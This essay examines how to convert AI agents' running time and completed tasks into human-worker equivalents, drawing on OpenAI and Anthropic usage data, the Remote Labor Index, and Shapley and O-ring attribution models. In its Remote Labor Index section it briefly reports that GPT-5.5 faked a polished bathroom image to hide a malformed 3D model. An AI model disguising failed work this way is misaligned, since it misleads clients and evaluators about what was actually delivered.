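Companies can record how long their agents run. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. This is 24.8 hours of running time for each day a person worked, about the same as one agent per person running day and night.

OpenAI's count of human workdays covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its data cover most but not all agent use, so the true ratio may be somewhat higher. Its figures for how many agents people run at the same time include subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task, but OpenAI does not specify whether the 3.1 also includes them. If it does, a task that an agent splits among five subagents could count for five times as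 much running time as one it does alone, with the same result.

Token use is also uneven. The top tenth of researchers use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, over ten times as much as the median researcher. The average of 3.1 could therefore come largely from a minority who run many agents at once.

Anthropic has published a higher ratio. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, logged six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

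Agent hours at Anthropic had first exceeded human hours in March. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article, the March total included both interactive agents and agents that ran on their own, while the August ratio excludes the autonomous ones. Growth from March to August must therefore have been even faster than it appears from the two figures.

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, in the same study, sessions with Claude, Anthropic's model, were waiting for a person to respond for 80 per cent of the elapsed time. It is unclear from the study's key findings whether the six agent hours per employee hour include this waiting. If they do, agents were active for 1.2 hours per employee hour; if they don't, sessions were open for 30. News accounts refer to hours "worked", which suggests that the figure excludes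 waiting, but this is weak evidence.

Any comparison between the companies depends on whether the 19 hours in Anthropic's research organisation include waiting. If they do, and researchers' agents wait as much as everyone else's, the active time is 3.8 hours, close to OpenAI's 3.1. If they don't, Anthropic's researchers get about six times as much running time from their agents as OpenAI's do. OpenAI does not define running time precisely either, so the two ratios are not enough to tell which company's researchers rely more on agents.

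Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can do. As an invented example of how this affects a count of hours, suppose an agent works for six minutes and then needs two minutes of a person's attention before it can continue. One person can respond 30 times an hour, and each response starts another six minutes of work, so the agents can work for at most three hours in total per hour of the person's attention. Four well-timed agents reach this limit. If the person opens 15 sessions instead, session time almost quadruples but output stays the same, because the agents still do only three hours of work per hour and wait 80 per cent of the time.

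Leaving sessions open may still be sensible, because a waiting agent uses little computing power and is ready whenever the person has a moment. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A company whose employees have little attention to spare and whose agents are cheap to run has good reason to let the agents wait, so its ratio of agent hours to human hours depends partly on whether employees close their sessions.

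Some of the agents' activity also goes into managing other agents. The share of interactive sessions that employees devote to "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents, rose from 10 to 22 per cent. This work may be worthwhile, but it is overhead for the remaining sessions.

### What it takes to get from running time to output

Estimates based on chips and memory measure capacity, or how much AI could run, while token totals and agent hours measure activity, or how much AI did run. A company could double its activity by having agents repeat failed tasks all night without raising N.

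Converting running time into output requires several more numbers. The table below uses invented values for two laboratories, each with 100 researchers and OpenAI's ratio of 3.1.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per day | 310 | 310 |
| Share of running time spent on tasks that succeed | 70% | 40% |
| Speed compared with a person | 4 times | the same |
| Share of finished work that is good enough to use and does not repeat other work | 80% | 50% |
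| Human workdays the useful work would have taken | 694 | 62 |
| Human workdays spent directing and checking agents | 40 | 40 |
| Net gain in human workdays | 654 | 22 |

The two laboratories have identical ratios, but one has about 30 times the net gain of the other. Even the last row measures human task time rather than N, which also depends on the work's value and how quickly returns to headcount diminish.

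Few of these numbers are available for real companies. OpenAI found that its agents' success rate generally rose between January and July 2026, at several levels of difficulty. It could judge success only in sessions with a clear outcome, so it left out uncertain cases. If agents fail more often in those cases, the true success rate is lower than reported.

Evidence on quality is mixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the institute, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked highest on its index of capabilities. The study that compared adopters of agents with non-adopters also found that colleagues at Anthropic deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. These results could both be true, since code can work well enough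 to keep even if its author could not do a whole job. Agents also do some kinds of work much more than others. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the tokens that OpenAI's research agents write.

The counts could be too low because Li and Bye's conversion accounts for an agent's longer working week but not for its speed, and they note that agents can work much faster than people. If the average agent did four hours of a person's work in one hour, and did it as well, then agents running for as many hours as 140 million employees work would do the work of 560 million. But an agent gains little from its speed when it has to wait for a person's answer.

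Duplicated work becomes a bigger problem as the number of agents grows. Agents that run the same model with similar instructions may try the same ideas, and someone has to divide the work beforehand and combine the results afterwards. In a July 2026 report, Epoch AI argues that such difficulties could limit progress even with millions of automated researchers. The range of 33 million to 171 million agents counts separate sessions, with no deduction for duplicated work.

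Checking AI output takes time that people could spend on other work. Even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their week to read everything their agents write, so presumably they read only part of it. This saves time but may cause problems later if they miss mistakes. The median employee there also spends 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year ago, though this is partly because the company has grown.

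A few records are closer to a measure of output than running time is. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions so it could work on improving its systems. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions moved. This suggests that agents now do work that colleagues used to do, but the evidence covers only one kind of work and doesn't give a number of workers.

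Forecasters must also estimate demand for the work that future capacity could do. Li and Bye calculate that if 20 per cent of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Demand will have to grow faster, prices will have to fall, or many of the agents will be idle. A commenter on their article considers it a big assumption that prices will stay at current levels, because they have been halving every quarter.

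*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which makes idle hardware less likely in the near future. But agents that are kept busy are not all equally valuable. Companies will probably use their first agents for the most profitable work, and if falling prices make it worthwhile to run a hundred million more, many of those will do work that nobody would have hired a person to do.

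## Counting the human hours that completed tasks would have taken

A forecaster can avoid most of the problems with tokens and running time by starting from the work that AI systems finished. The forecaster lists the tasks AI attempted, estimates the human task time of each (how long a skilled person would have needed), multiplies that time by the AI's success rate, and adds up the hours. Dividing the total by a working year, here 2,000 hours, gives a number of workers. The table applies this method to a year of AI use at an invented company.

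| Kind of task | Number attempted | Human task time each | Success rate | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixes | 20,000 | 0.5 hours | 90% | 9,000 |
| Short analyses | 4,000 | 3 hours | 70% | 8,400 |
| Whole projects | 500 | 20 hours | 30% | 3,000 |
| Total | | | | 20,400 |

The total is equivalent to 10.2 workers. If the forecaster counted failed tasks too, the total would be 32,000 hours, or 16 workers, and most of the difference comes from the 500 whole projects. This method is clearly better than counting running time, because an agent that fails all night adds nothing to the total. But the forecaster needs two numbers for every kind of task, and both are hardest to get for the long projects.

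### Estimating human task time

The most direct way to learn how long a task takes is to time skilled people doing it, as METR does with software tasks. METR uses these measurements to calculate a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Timing experts is slow and expensive, so it can cover only a small, fixed set of tasks. The result also depends on who does the work, because someone who already knows a program can often repair it much faster than an equally skilled newcomer.

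Anthropic (2026) covers far more tasks by having Claude make the estimates. Its researchers sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer product, and a million transcripts from the API, which mostly businesses use to build Claude into their own software. For each, Claude estimated how long the task would have taken a person without AI and how long it took with AI, and judged whether the task succeeded.

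These estimates suggest that Claude can complete longer tasks than METR's tests indicate. METR's benchmark gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the conversations, a time horizon of about 2 hours. In Anthropic's data, the success rate falls to half for tasks of around 3.5 hours on the API and around 19 hours on Claude.ai. Anthropic points out that users can split a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, and that they tend to bring tasks they expect Claude to succeed at.

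The second of these explanations is not a problem for counting completed work. The forecaster needs the success rate on tasks that people actually delegate, even if those are the easy ones, as long as the forecaster doesn't apply that rate to the tasks people keep for themselves. The first explanation is more serious, because if a user guided Claude through a 19-hour task step by step, the user did some of the 19 hours' worth of work.

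The user's time must also be subtracted from the total. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says* describes an earlier analysis of 100,000 conversations, in which work that would take a person about 90 minutes was finished roughly 80 per cent faster with Claude. If this means the time fell by 80 per cent, each task still took about 18 minutes, and the saving was about 72 minutes, not 90.

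Allowing for failure makes a larger difference. Anthropic estimated from the time savings alone that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. Multiplying each saving by the chance that the task succeeded reduced the estimate to 1.2 points for Claude.ai tasks and 1.0 for API tasks. These lower estimates depend on Claude's own judgement of whether it succeeded.

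OpenAI similarly uses an AI classifier on its researchers' sessions with coding agents. It groups the tasks by how long a person would probably take and checks how often the agents succeeded in each group. The published charts leave out groups with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which may remove some of the longest tasks.

Agents also needed more steering as tasks became more complex. As noted earlier, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved a human intervention, but that figure doesn't measure how much the interventions contributed. A researcher might have spent a minute approving a plan, or might have noticed that the agent had misunderstood the experiment and kept it from wasting the day. In both cases, the simple method would count a six-hour task as six hours of AI work.

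Subtracting the researcher's time solves part of the problem. If staff at the invented company spent 5,000 hours writing requests, answering questions and checking results, the net saving would be 15,400 hours, or 7.7 workers instead of 10.2. This is a fair estimate of the time people and AI saved together. But if the agent would have failed without one minute of the researcher's advice, it makes little sense to credit the researcher with one minute of a six-hour task and the agent with the rest.

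### Projects that a client would accept

Freelance projects offer a stricter test because a client either accepts the finished work or doesn't. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 240 such projects, including animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the job and the professional's finished version.

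The freelancers also reported how long each project took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9 hours, about the same as for a random sample of jobs on Upwork. The median price was $200. These times are more realistic than a model's estimates because they come from people who were paid to do the work, but nobody timed the work and some of the projects were several years old.

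An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the whole project without help. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that are accepted. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time.

In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or six projects. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheaper work. Many failures were basic. Some agents delivered corrupt files, and some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

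Scores have risen quickly since then. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newest score is 41.3 per cent, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Hinchcliffe (2026) cites this score in *The Looming Labor Cliff* from Anthropic's published comparisons, which also put Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 per cent.

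Some of the increase up to July came from better testing conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a spending limit of $30 per project in the original tests. In the July round, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. These conditions are reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but the cost matters to a client. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every attempt, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals. The true figure was lower because most attempts did not reach the limit.

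The benchmark's 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. If Fable 5.2's successes are spread evenly across short and long projects, its 41.3 per cent success rate equals about 2,500 of those hours, or one and a quarter workers for a year. An even spread is plausible because the Center for AI Safety found that earlier models' success rates did not fall on projects that took professionals longer. Those models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A forecaster therefore can't apply the success rate on coding tasks of a certain length to other work of the same length.

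The center also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. It adjusted the judge to match human decisions on four earlier agents, then applied it to newer models. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 per cent for the human evaluators, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. Catching this requires opening and inspecting the 3D file, which the AI judge could not do reliably.

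This is a reason for caution about the success rates from Anthropic and OpenAI, since both companies use AI to judge success. Their judges may be more accurate, because they assess mainly text and code, where success is often easier to recognise. But the error could still be large. If the invented company's judge overstated the success rate of whole projects by a factor of 2.5, the rate would appear to be 75 per cent instead of 30, and the total would be about 12.5 workers instead of 10.2.

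An AI with a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index could still be unable to replace some freelancers, because the projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and exclude work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on this and two similar benchmarks to rise as AI becomes more useful in practice, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could do all the work of a profession.

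Epoch AI's tests on its own work include more of what the freelance projects leave out, such as gathering the context for a task. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65 per cent of the marks. Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on two fifths of the freelance projects, but it still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees in the November test described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

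Partial marks are hard to turn into hours. Suppose an article would take an employee 20 hours and the AI's draft earns 65 per cent of the marks. A forecaster could credit the AI with 13 hours, or with none, because nobody could publish the draft as it stands. The draft's value depends on how long an employee needs to finish it. Correcting the references might take an hour. If the draft answers the wrong question, the employee may have to start again, having already spent time reading it.

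### When cheap work is worth less than the hours it replaces

Even if every task succeeds and every estimate of human task time is exact, the total number of human hours can still be a poor guide to value. People buy more work when it is cheaper, and the extra work is worth less to them.

Suppose customers buy 500/p hours of some kind of work at a price of p dollars an hour. When only people can do the work, at $50 an hour, customers buy 10 hours. An AI then offers work of the same quality at $1 for each hour the work would take a person, and customers buy 500 hours' worth. The simple method counts this as 500 hours of human work.

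To find the added value, consider what each extra hour is worth to the customers. They buy the 10th hour only if the price is $50 or less, the 100th at $5 or less and the 500th at $1 or less. In general, the hour numbered q is worth 500/q dollars. Adding up the worth of the hours from the 10th to the 500th gives

∫ (500/q) dq, from 10 to 500 = 500 × ln(500/10) = 500 × ln 50 ≈ $1,956,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Customers spend $500 in total both before and after the price falls, so they get the whole $1,956 as a gain. At $50 an hour, it would pay for about 39 hours of human work, less than a tenth of the 500 that the forecaster counted.

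The gap widens as the AI gets cheaper:

| Price per hour of work | Hours bought | Value added | Value added, in hours at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 20 | $347 | 7 |
| $10 | 50 | $805 | 16 |
| $5 | 100 | $1,151 | 23 |
| $1 | 500 | $1,956 | 39 |
| $0.10 | 5,000 | $3,107 | 62 |

When the price falls from a dollar to ten cents, the number of hours grows tenfold but the value added grows by only 59 per cent. A forecaster who tracked only hours could easily mistake the effect of falling prices for a tenfold increase in useful output.

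The result depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If customers wanted exactly 10 hours whatever the price, the AI would save them $490, worth 9.8 hours at $50, and the simple method would be almost right. That method works well for tasks that people would have paid for anyway, such as a company's annual accounts, but badly for tasks they request because they cost almost nothing. Demand can also change for reasons other than price. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours of work, so a demand curve from before AI may soon become inaccurate.

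Converting the gain into 39 hours also assumes that extra workers could do other work worth $50 an hour. If they could do only this kind of work, they too would run out of valuable tasks and would need 490 more hours to produce the same results. The first assumption is more realistic for a narrow task in a large economy, since a person who has finished the useful translations can switch to other work instead of translating junk mail.

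Ordinary office computers show how far the two measures can diverge. If a clerk adds two long numbers in ten seconds and a computer does a billion additions a second, the computer matches ten billion clerks and does nearly 1,400 working years of one clerk's adding every second. But most of this arithmetic serves to redraw the screen or check for new messages, and no business would have hired a clerk to do it by hand. The computer is valuable because of the documents, payments and designs that people make with it, and it is worth far less to its owner than ten billion salaries.

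Mazeika and colleagues point out one way AI may differ from such machines. When electronic calculators took over the work of people who calculated for a living, those people could retrain for work that calculators couldn't do. An AI with general cognitive skills might be able to do their new jobs too. That would make it much more valuable than a calculator, but people would still give it many tasks that were hardly worth doing.

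### Work that people would not have done without AI

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated on average that 27 per cent of their work with Claude would not have been done without it. They used Claude for 59 per cent of their work at the time, so this was about a sixth of all their work.

In Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, respondents had to count only work that "no one would have done" if Claude hadn't. They chose from bands such as 0–20 or 20–40 per cent. If Anthropic used the middle of each band, the true average of respondents' estimates could be anywhere from 17 to 37 per cent. Respondents also had to imagine a year without Claude, which few could check against experience.

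Much of the additional work was useful but not urgent, such as documentation, extra tests, interactive charts and small tools. The staff also explored ideas that would have taken too much work to try by hand. Separately, Anthropic found that 8.6 per cent of tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, fixed minor annoyances that people would normally put off.

If a company could have paid an engineer to do a task and chose not to, it presumably valued the task at less than the engineer's time. So for about a quarter of the work in the survey, human task time is only an upper limit on the value, which could be far lower. The method fits the other three quarters better, although some of that work would have happened later without Claude, and getting a result a month early is worth less than getting one that would otherwise never have existed.

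There are exceptions, because companies also leave valuable work undone when they can't find the right person. One backend engineer built a complex user interface with Claude and said it was far better than they could have made alone. It might have been worth hiring a specialist, but perhaps none was available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model helped engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", which move large programs from one system to another. Such migrations could be very valuable even though nobody would have attempted them by hand.

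The 27 per cent figure comes from a time when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were the company's most capable models, and its staff now run agents for many more hours. The share could have grown if people found more small jobs to hand over, or shrunk if agents took on work that was always essential. To get a current estimate, a company could record before each task whether its staff would do it themselves, ask a colleague, postpone it or drop it if no AI were available. The forecaster could then count the full human task time only for the first two answers.

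## Complementarity: why joint output has no unique division

If one minute of a researcher's advice saves a six-hour agent task from failure, more accurate timing will not tell a forecaster how to split the credit. The advice was useless without the agent's work, and the agent's work would have been useless without the advice. The general argument that such output has no correct division has four steps:

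1. People and AI work on the same product.
2. Each makes the other more productive, so together they produce more than the sum of what they would produce alone.
3. The excess exists only when both are present.
4. No fact about how they produced it assigns the excess to one or the other.

If all four steps hold, the output has no unique division into a human part and an AI part. People and AI help each other in this way in some kinds of work but not in others. Most of the theoretical dispute concerns step 4, because economists have proposed several rules for dividing the excess.

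### A worked example

Suppose the people in a company would produce 100 units of output without AI, and the AI would produce 10 without people. Together they produce 180, which is 70 more than their combined output if each worked alone.

Removing the AI would reduce the company's output from 180 units to 100, a loss of 80. Removing the people would reduce it to 10, a loss of 170. If a forecaster credits each side with the loss its removal would cause, the credits add up to 250, which exceeds actual output by 70 because those 70 units are counted in both losses. Crediting each side with what it could produce alone accounts for only 110 units and leaves 70 unassigned.

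Adding the two sides one after the other always gives the right total, but the split depends on the order. If the AI comes first, it gets 10 and the people get 170. If the people come first, they get 100 and the AI gets 80. Because they worked at the same time, the forecaster can't determine from the work which order to use.

Pullen (2001), in *A Linguistic Analysis of the Marginal Productivity Theory of Distribution*, makes the same point with a man who digs a ditch. He can dig 10 metres a day with his bare hands and 200 with a spade, so the spade seems to do 95 per cent of the work. But the spade digs nothing without the man, so by the same test he does all of it.

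If neither side should get less than it could produce alone, the AI's credit must lie between 10 and 80 units, or between 6 and 44 per cent of the total. Under any rule that meets this condition, it would be wrong to claim that AI did most of this company's work. The figure of 80 is still a good measure of how much the company would lose without its AI. The remote-worker equivalent doesn't require dividing the output, because it compares one whole team with another.

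### The Shapley value

The best-known rule for dividing joint output is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It gives each participant the average amount by which output rises when they join the group, taken over all possible joining orders with equal weight. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) applies the rule to simple models of production and trade.

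With two participants there are only two orders, so the calculation is short:

AI: ½ × 10 + ½ × 80 = 45

People: ½ × 100 + ½ × 170 = 135

The two values add up to 180. Each side gets what it could produce alone plus half of the 70 extra units.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*. The values must add up to the whole output, and participants who contribute nothing must get nothing. Relabelling the participants must not change what each of them gets. If the same participants do two jobs, each participant's value for the two jobs together must equal the sum of their values for each job.

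Step 4 of the argument still holds even though the conditions pick out a single division, because someone who rejects one of the conditions can reasonably reach another answer. For example, a forecaster could divide the 180 units in proportion to what each side produces alone, which gives the AI 16.4 and the people 163.6. This rule breaks the condition about two jobs. Suppose the company also has a job on which people and AI each produce 50 alone and 100 together. Dividing the jobs separately gives the AI 66.4 units in total, while dividing them as one job gives it 80. This inconsistency is a good reason to prefer the Shapley value for consistent accounts, but it doesn't show who caused the output.

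The Shapley value also depends on how the forecaster counts participants. An AI system consists of a model and the chips that run it, and neither works without the other. If they count as separate participants, there are six orders instead of two. The people's value falls from 135 to 123.3, and the model and chips get 28.3 each. Together they get 56.7, about a quarter more than the same system gets for the same work when it counts as one participant.

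### How easily one input can replace the other

The size of the excess depends on how well people and AI can substitute for each other. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES for short. In a simple version,

Y = [(aH)^ρ + (bA)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Here a and b convert people and AI into output, ρ (rho) sets how they combine, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 2 and AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to people, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of AI to people by about 2 per cent. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, uses this kind of function for work such as drafting and coding, and assumes σ is above 1.

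The table keeps the output of people alone at 100 and of AI alone at 10, and changes only the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output together | AI's credit if added first | AI's credit if added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 134 | 10 | 34 |
| 2 | 173 | 10 | 73 |
| 1.94 | 180 | 10 | 80 |
| 1.5 | 314 | 10 | 214 |

An infinite elasticity (ρ = 1) means that people and AI are perfect substitutes. Their outputs add up and the order doesn't matter, so division is easy. This is the case when a person and an AI translate separate letters. At any lower elasticity, there is an excess to divide. The company in the example corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.94.

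At an elasticity of 1, the CES function becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, for example Y = H^0.6 × A^0.4. Neither people nor AI can produce anything alone, because output is zero when either input is zero. If joint output is 180, removing either one therefore reduces output by 180. The possible credit for AI ranges from 0 to 180, and the Shapley value gives each side 90.

With strict complements, the elasticity of substitution is zero and output depends only on the scarcer input. Suppose every report takes one hour of a person's time and one hour of an agent's. With 100 human hours and 80 agent hours, the company produces 80 reports. Another agent hour would add a report and another human hour would add nothing, so if credit is based on what an extra hour adds, the agents get all of it. If the company raises its agent hours to 120, it produces 100 reports and human hours become scarce. The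 same method now gives people all the credit, even though each report still takes an hour of both.

Shapley's example of strict complements is a market in gloves, where a pair sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless. If there are eight right gloves and seven left ones, competition would drive the price of right gloves to zero. The Shapley value gives the owner of each right glove 34 cents and the owner of each left glove 61 cents.

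Economists use the word "complements" in two senses. In the broader sense, each input makes the other more productive. With constant returns, this holds at every finite elasticity of substitution, and it is enough to create the attribution problem. Models of automation often use a narrower sense, reserving the term *gross complements* for inputs with an elasticity of 1 or less. People and AI could therefore be substitutes in the narrower sense while their joint output still has no unique division.

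Using a single elasticity is also a simplification. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects economic growth, uses one constant value of ρ for human and AI labour, but notes that the real pattern of substitution is likely to be much more complex and to change over time. An elasticity estimated from last year's coding tools may therefore not apply to this year's agents.

### Payment by marginal product

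Another way to divide output is to credit each worker with the marginal product of labour, which is the output one more worker would add, and each unit of AI with the marginal product of AI. This rule has long served as a theory of wages. In 1899 the economist John Bates Clark wrote that a frictionless market would give every agent of production "the amount of wealth which that agent creates", in a passage reproduced in HET Website's *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution*.

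For the rule to work as a division, the payments have to add up to the total. Lee (2010), in *The product exhaustion theorem*, traces the proof to Philip Wicksteed in 1894. A. W. Flux pointed out in the same year that it follows from a theorem by the mathematician Leonhard Euler. If doubling both inputs exactly doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale, then

Y = H × (marginal product of people) + A × (marginal product of AI).

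In the Cobb–Douglas example with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, crediting each unit of input with its marginal product gives the people 60 per cent of the 180 units, or 108, and the AI 72. Shares calculated this way add up to less than the output if returns to scale diminish, and to more than the output if returns increase. Pullen describes a log that one man cannot move but two can roll 20 metres. Each man's marginal product is the full 20 metres, because the log would not move without him, so the two marginal products add up to 40 metres.

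The economist J. A. Hobson objected that separating the contributions of workers and equipment would count some output twice. *Economic essays* credits Wicksteed with disproving this mathematically. Hobson's objection is correct if we credit each side with the output lost when it is removed completely, as the total of 250 shows. It fails for small changes under constant returns, where, by Euler's theorem, the credits add up exactly to total output.

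But credits that add up needn't show who produced what. Pullen argues that when a company hires one more worker, the extra output comes from that worker together with everything already there, even though the equipment hasn't changed. In the 100/10/180 example, assuming a CES function, 1 per cent more people would add 1 unit of output without AI and about 1.36 units with it. The people's payment therefore includes part of what the AI made possible, and the AI's payment includes part of what the people made possible. Under constant returns, Euler's theorem guarantees that a company paying workers their whole marginal product has exactly enough left to cover its equipment, so Pullen is mistaken in arguing that it would have nothing left.

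Many later economists dropped Clark's moral claim but kept the mathematics. Marginal products are useful for deciding whether to hire another person or buy more computing power, and neither decision requires judging who made the existing output.

The Shapley value can also differ from payment by marginal product. Shapley compares the two for a landlord who needs peasants to work his field and peasants who have no land of their own. Suppose one peasant grows 10 sacks of corn, two grow 18 and three grow 24. If three peasants each receive the marginal product of the third, which is 6 sacks, the landlord keeps the remaining 6. The Shapley value gives the landlord 13 sacks and each peasant about 3.7, because the landlord is essential to any harvest and each peasant can be partly replaced.

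The Shapley value and division by marginal product agree when there are many small participants and returns to scale are constant. With many small participants, the Shapley value gives each one its marginal product, averaged as the whole group grows from nothing to full size in fixed proportions. Under constant returns, marginal products stay the same throughout that growth, so the average equals the marginal product at full size. In the Cobb–Douglas example, this gives people 108 units and AI 72, whereas treating the people as one participant and the AI as another gives 90 each. A forecaster using the Shapley value must therefore decide whether to treat a workforce as one participant or thousands.

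### Teams and the O-ring model

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described the problem for human teams in a 1972 paper on *team production*, meaning work whose output is not a sum of separate individual outputs. When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, you can't tell from the total weight loaded how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz suggested that firms deal with this by having someone monitor how hard each person works.

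*Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams* (2002) separates two problems. A team member's contribution may be costly to measure, in which case better monitoring would help. Or the members may produce a synergy, which makes it fundamentally impossible to find their separate contributions. Detailed logs of every prompt and edit can help with the first problem but not the second. Counting agent hours is similar to the monitoring that Alchian and Demsetz describe, since it measures the inputs to work whose output nobody can divide.

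Some teams depend on each member so heavily that one mistake ruins the result. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named this model after the rubber seal that failed in the space shuttle Challenger. Production takes n tasks, and the quality of each, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that remains after someone has done that task. With equipment held fixed, expected output per worker is proportional to

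q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Because the qualities multiply, an improvement in one task is worth more when the others are done well. Suppose a person and an AI each do one of two tasks on a product worth up to $100, and the AI's quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the person's quality is 0.9, the product's value rises from $45 to $81, a gain of $36. If the person's quality is 0.5, the same improvement adds only $20. Kremer also assumes that quantity can't make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. Ten agents that each do a task badly may likewise be worth less than one that does it well.

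In a ten-task version of the model, failure in any one task destroys the entire output, so crediting each task with the whole loss would assign ten times the actual output. Workers in Kremer's model still receive definite wages, which together with payments for equipment add up to exactly the firm's revenue, because many firms compete for workers whose skills they can observe. This competition sets a price for skill, and no one has to determine which part of the product each worker caused.

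Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks, which leaves the worker more time for the rest. In an invented example, a consultant divides a day between analysis and writing and does each at a quality of 0.6, so the report is worth $36 out of a possible $100. If an AI does the analysis, also at 0.6, and the consultant spends the whole day writing, at a quality of 0.9, the report is worth $54. All the improvement is in the writing, but the consultant had time for it only because the AI did the analysis.

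Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the return from automating the others, so a company may do best to automate several at once. They also find that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of the work. Common indices of a job's exposure to AI add up the risk task by task, so they overstate how much labour AI will displace when tasks depend on one another in this way.

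### When AI tries first and people handle the rest

Ide and Talamàs (2026) show in *The Turing Valley* that the gap between joint performance and that of AI alone need not equal the marginal product of labour. A forecaster who gives up on dividing the total therefore cannot rely on this gap to measure what people add.

In the model, solving a problem takes two kinds of knowledge. AI is stronger in one and people in the other. Nobody can tell in advance who can solve a given problem, so someone has to try it, and each attempt takes one unit of time. The AI tries first and passes the problems it fails to solve to a person. Computing power is plentiful, so human time is the scarce resource.

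One of their proofs starts from figures equivalent to the following. Out of 100 problems, AI solves 40, people solve 20 of the remaining 60, and 40 stay unsolved. The gap between joint and AI-only performance is 20 problems in 100, or 0.2 per problem. But people worked on only 60 problems, so each unit of their time produced 20/60, or about 0.33, of a solution. In general,

marginal product of labour = (joint success rate − AI success rate) / (1 − AI success rate).

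If people and AI both had to work on every problem from the start, people would spend 100 units of time to add the same 20 solutions. The marginal product would then be 0.2, the same as the gap.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose an improved AI solves 70 of the 100 problems, including 9 that people used to solve and 21 that nobody could. People now solve 11 of the remaining 30. The gap has fallen from 20 problems to 11, but each unit of human time now produces 0.37 of a solution instead of 0.33, because people waste less time on problems that are beyond them. People's time can therefore become more valuable even as tests show them adding less to an AI's score.

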